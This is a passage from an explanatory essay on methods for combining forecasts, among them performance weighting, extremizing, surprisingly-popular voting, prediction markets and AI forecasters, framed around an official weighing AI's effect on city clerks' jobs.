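The calibration score is roughly the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do this badly through bad luck. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration is below a cut-off get no weight.

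Suppose two experts each give ranges for 20 seed questions. Four true values fall outside the first expert's ranges, two above and two below, which gives a calibration score of 0.62. Eight fall outside the second expert's ranges, four above and four below, which gives a score of 0.006. Even if the second expert's information score is twice as high because the ranges are narrower, the first expert gets about 50 times as much weight. If each of the official's ten informed people had about 50 times the weight of each of the other ninety, the combined forecast would rise from 18% to 78%.

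Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 on 33 studies. When they used some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to check them, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 studies. The advantage came from narrower ranges, since the performance-weighted forecasts were somewhat less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) also supports choosing people by their record. Small groups of elite forecasters beat groups three times as large, and choosing elite forecasters mattered much more than whether they used a market or a poll. But finding them took thousands of forecasters and hundreds of questions over several years.

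The seed questions also have to resemble the real one. If the official asked only about test scores due next spring, the engineer could earn a large weight without knowing anything about the council or the unions.

### Pushing the average outwards

An average can be too timid even when everyone is equally well informed, because each person holds only part of the evidence. "Extremizing" corrects for this. The organiser averages the forecasts' log-odds (the logarithms of their odds) and multiplies the result by a factor a, which is larger than 1:

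combined log-odds = a × average log-odds

If five people each say 70%, their odds are 7 to 3. Extremizing by a factor of 2 means squaring the odds, which gives 49 to 9, or about 84%.

The right factor depends on how much evidence the five forecasters share. Suppose they all started at 50% and each then saw a separate piece of evidence that took them to 70%. Someone who had seen all five pieces would be at 99%, which corresponds to a factor of 5. But if the five are colleagues who read the same memo, the right answer is 70%, and any factor above 1 counts the same evidence more than once.

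In 2014, Satopää and colleagues tested extremizing on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, and it beat several standard ways of averaging. According to Tetlock and Gardner's book *Superforecasting*, extremizing helped ordinary teams more than teams of superforecasters, who were already good at sharing what they knew.

The usual formula also assumes that people started at 50%. If they started at 10% and their separate evidence took each of them to 30%, the combined forecast should be above 30%, but with a factor of 2 the formula gives 16%. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden showed that pushing the average away from the starting probability, instead of away from 50%, gives better guarantees. In this example, that gives 62% with the same factor. The difference matters for transformative technology because most people start from a low probability.

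Extremizing doesn't move the forecast towards an informed minority's view either, because it strengthens whatever the whole group already leans towards. Averaging the log-odds of the official's 100 people gives 15%, which leans towards "no", so extremizing by a factor of 2 lowers the forecast to 3%.

### The surprisingly popular answer

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy described a method that can choose a minority's answer over the majority's. Each person answers a question and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The organiser then chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted. If 35% say yes and the average prediction for yes was 20%, the organiser chooses yes, although 65% said no.

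One example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large, famous city, and they expect others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect most others to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predicted.

The same reasoning works for a forecast. Suppose 35% of researchers would come across convincing evidence for a claim if it were true, and 10% would come across misleading evidence for it if it were false. Everyone knows these rates but nobody is sure whether the claim is true, so their predictions of the "yes" vote fall somewhere between 10% and 35%. The actual vote will be close to either 10% or 35%, so a vote above the average prediction means the claim is probably true.

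Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and artwork prices, all of which already had answers. It made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. Rutchick and colleagues (2020) tested it on real forecasts of American football, basketball and the 2018 midterm elections. It did slightly better than other methods when the researchers used only people who had shown that they knew the subject. This is encouraging, but the gain was much smaller than on state capitals, and none of the events was more than a season away.

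An organised group could easily manipulate this method. Suppose 10 out of 100 people say yes and everyone predicts that 15% will, so the answer is no because yes got fewer votes than predicted. If a company's employees replace 10 of the people who said no, and they all say yes and predict 0%, the vote for yes rises to 20%, the average prediction falls to 13.5%, and the answer becomes yes. Paying people for accurate predictions would make this lie cost money, but probably not enough to deter a company that wants a large contract.

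The method can also fail when everyone is honest. If AI researchers underestimate how many of their colleagues expect rapid progress, "soon" will look surprisingly popular whether or not it is true.

### Letting insiders trade

In a prediction market, people give themselves more weight by betting more. The economist Robin Hanson designed a version in which a sponsor pays for the information. A trader who moves the price of a contract from p₀ to p receives

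b ln(p/p₀) if the event happens, and b ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) if it doesn't,

where b sets the size of the sponsor's subsidy and a negative amount is a loss. Suppose b is $1,000, the price implies a 10% chance, and the engineer believes the chance is 60%. If he moves the price to 60%, he gains $1,792 if he is right and loses $811 if he is wrong, so he expects to make about $750. Stopping anywhere else would earn him less on average. The official can then read his probability from the price without knowing that he exists.

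Prediction markets seem to get most of their accuracy from a small minority of traders. Direct Message News' *Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts* (2026) reports that about 3% of traders on Polymarket, a large betting site, produced its accuracy, and that the other traders' losses paid for it. Prices can be inaccurate when few traders know the subject. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026) found in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* that markets did worse than simple statistical rules.

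Hanson has long argued that insiders should be free to trade in such markets. If the purpose of a market is to inform people, then it makes little sense to keep out those who know the most. Critics answer that other traders will leave if they expect to lose to insiders. The secrets also belong to the employer, whose rivals can read the price too. And an insider may be able to change the result. An engineer who has bet against a June release could find reasons to delay it. (Hanson's subsidy deals with part of the first problem, because the sponsor will trade with an insider when nobody else wants to.)

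Some of this has already happened at AI companies. In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets. The data firm Unusual Whales found that 13 new Polymarket accounts had bet roughly $300,000 on the right outcome in the two days before OpenAI launched its web browser in October 2025. In December 2025 traders suspected that a Google insider ran an account that had won large sums betting on the company's search rankings and the release of its Gemini 3 model. In the last two cases, the timing and profits are only circumstantial evidence of insider trading, since a lucky or well-connected outsider could have made the same bets.

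These bets were on launches and rankings, which are settled within weeks. Markets give insiders much less reason to reveal what they know about the distant future. Suppose an insider expects to double his money on average. That is a return of about 15% a year if the contract pays out in five years, but only 3.5% if it pays out in twenty, which is about what he could get from a government bond. Some sites pay interest on stakes, which helps, but someone who expects AI to transform the economy may have better uses for the money.

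A market price is also hard to interpret. As a writer for the Lowy Institute points out, nobody can tell whether a trader is acting on inside information or on the mood of social media. In a small market, a few people may be enough to move the price. פרל (2026), in *פולימרקט בבחירות בישראל* ("Polymarket in the Israeli elections"), describes how two accounts raised the price of a contract from 0.7 to 6.65 cents. Informed traders can profit by correcting such a move, but only if the market has some and they are confident that the other side doesn't know something they don't. A founder who is about to raise billions could afford to push up the price of a contract on AGI for a while.

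An AI company could avoid several of these problems by running a market for its own staff, with points instead of money, and publishing the prices. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) says he tested play money more than twenty years ago and found that markets don't need real stakes. Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied internal markets at Google, Ford and a third company, and found that the markets' forecasts had an average squared error as much as 25% lower than those of the companies' own experts. But Google's traders were too optimistic about Google, and the prices in any internal market will reflect the biases staff share as well as what they know.

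### A million forecasts

The largest test of public forecasting sites, first circulated as *The knowability of the future*, came out in October 2026. Dickerson, Gilead and colleagues examined 1,014,122 forecasts from Metaculus and the betting sites Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold. The forecasts covered ten years and twelve subjects, from elections to technology, and were made between a few hours and several years in advance.

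Overall, events that the crowds gave a probability of p% happened about p% of the time. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) ("Israeli scientists tried to answer a question") reports that this was already true a quarter of the way through a contract's life. After that, forecasts improved mainly because traders got better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

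Tabarrok (2026) praises this calibration in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, writing, "Can't beat that." Decker (2026) objects in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* that forecasts can be perfectly calibrated and still useless, like those of the forecaster who said "30%" every morning. Calibration is therefore a good reason to treat a market's 20% as a 20% chance, but it doesn't show how informative the market's forecasts are.

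The crowds also systematically overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those of events involving elections.

The finding that crowds overestimate technology may be compatible with the record on AI, even though most groups expected too little there. The technology questions on these sites include many about whether a company will launch something by a certain date, and companies are often late. Benchmark scores and mathematical proofs came earlier than expected. Lowering every AI forecast because crowds overestimate technology would have made the errors of 2025 and 2026 worse.

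### AI forecasters

AI systems can now make forecasts. They don't own shares or have a reputation to defend, so the official might hope their forecasts are free of self-interest.

AI models have become good at forecasting very quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how well they would have done on the newer questions.

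Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that many of the harder questions could be answered from sports or climate databases, and that AI systems might simply copy market prices. One older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has a reason to object, but Dominus (2026) found something similar in *The Copier Line*. Of the forecasters on the benchmark with enough settled market questions to test, 442 did worse than the market price they had been given, and none clearly beat it. The superforecasters didn't clearly beat it either.

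A live contest avoids the problem of the old human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be luck, compared with 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A year before *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) wrote that AI couldn't compete with the best humans. He now thinks it is close (he has since begun working with an AI forecasting company).

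So on short-range questions, the official can in a few minutes get a forecast about as good as a skilled human's, but she can't get many independent ones by asking several systems. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 settled questions to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical for people. By the formula for crowds, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and a thousand only 1.3.

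The true figure may be lower, because Spiro measured each error as the gap between the forecast and the outcome, and part of that gap is luck that affects every forecaster in the same way. If two systems correctly give an event a 60% chance and it doesn't happen, both are off by 0.6 without sharing any bias. The models were also much weaker than today's. But adding more systems doesn't seem to help now either. When Wilson combined all 274 bots, they trailed the professionals by 12 points per question, far more than the ten best did.

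Because their errors are correlated, AI systems amount to a single source of advice, though it can still be useful. It is less clearly impartial on questions about AI, since the engineer's company may have trained the model, and every model has been trained on years of company announcements and articles dismissing them. So far, the errors don't look like hype. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, and AI solved one in September. The AI systems seem to have picked up the caution of the people they learned from, so the official would mostly have heard the old consensus again on the subject where she most needs a fresh opinion.

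### When the disagreement doesn't matter

The official doesn't always need to know who is right. A precaution is worth its cost when

probability > cost of the precaution / loss it would avert

Suppose a training course for the clerks costs $300,000 and would save the city $10 million if the software arrived. The course is worth its cost if the chance of that is above 3%. A sceptic who puts the chance at 5% expects the course to save $500,000, and a believer who puts it at 40% expects it to save $4 million. Both should support paying for the course, so they don't need to agree on the forecast first.

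If the city could avert the same loss only with a $2 million reorganisation, the threshold would be 20%, so the sceptic should refuse and the believer should go ahead. Better forecasts are worth paying for only when a decision's threshold lies between the two views, as it does here. In the last section, proof of what the engineer's model could do raised the official's estimate from 10% to 24%. That increase would have changed her decision about the reorganisation but not about the course.

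The loss in the formula is only the part that the precaution would prevent. If the course would save only $100,000 of the $10 million, it isn't worth $300,000 even if the software is certain to come. People who warn of enormous losses often leave this out, and then even a small probability seems to justify almost any expense. The official should ask the engineer how he knows that the precaution would work, and be as sceptical of his answer as of the date he forecasts.

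Sarma and colleagues advise governments to plan by scenario instead of preparing for a single date. Military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and would be very serious. The official could do the same with three cases: little change by 2031, software that does half of the clerks' tasks, and software that does all of them. Teaching the clerks to check automated decisions would be useful in at least two of the three. She would still need the threshold to decide which expensive measures to leave out, because she can't decide that from a list of scenarios alone.

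Sarma and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance what would make planners reconsider. Their examples include AI systems that complete several-week software projects on their own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. They think that changes to the workforce can mostly wait for visible effects on jobs. That is sensible if retraining is quick, but if it takes two years, the official needs an earlier sign, such as a product on sale that gets 95 of her 100 old planning applications right.

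They would also like forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the risk would change under a different policy, because a probability alone doesn't show whether acting would help. AI systems could answer thousands of these questions cheaply. But Alexander reports that about a year ago AI systems were significantly worse at them than at ordinary questions, and researchers are still measuring how much they have improved.

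### Knowing better and deciding

Even if the engineer turns out to be the best forecaster and everyone can see it, it doesn't follow that he should decide what happens to the clerks. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund imagines replying to an expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

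Estlund accepts that some people know better than others, even about politics. But he argues that authority over people needs a justification they could reasonably accept, and they can reasonably disagree about who is wise. A pilot's right to give passengers orders comes from the law and from their decision to board, as well as from her skill, so a passenger who was a better pilot wouldn't be entitled to take over the controls.

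The official can therefore defer to the engineer about the probability without letting him choose the policy. That choice also depends on how bad it is for a 58-year-old clerk to lose her job and how much the city should spend to prevent it. The engineer can't answer those questions from his test results, and the clerks and voters have a better claim to be asked.
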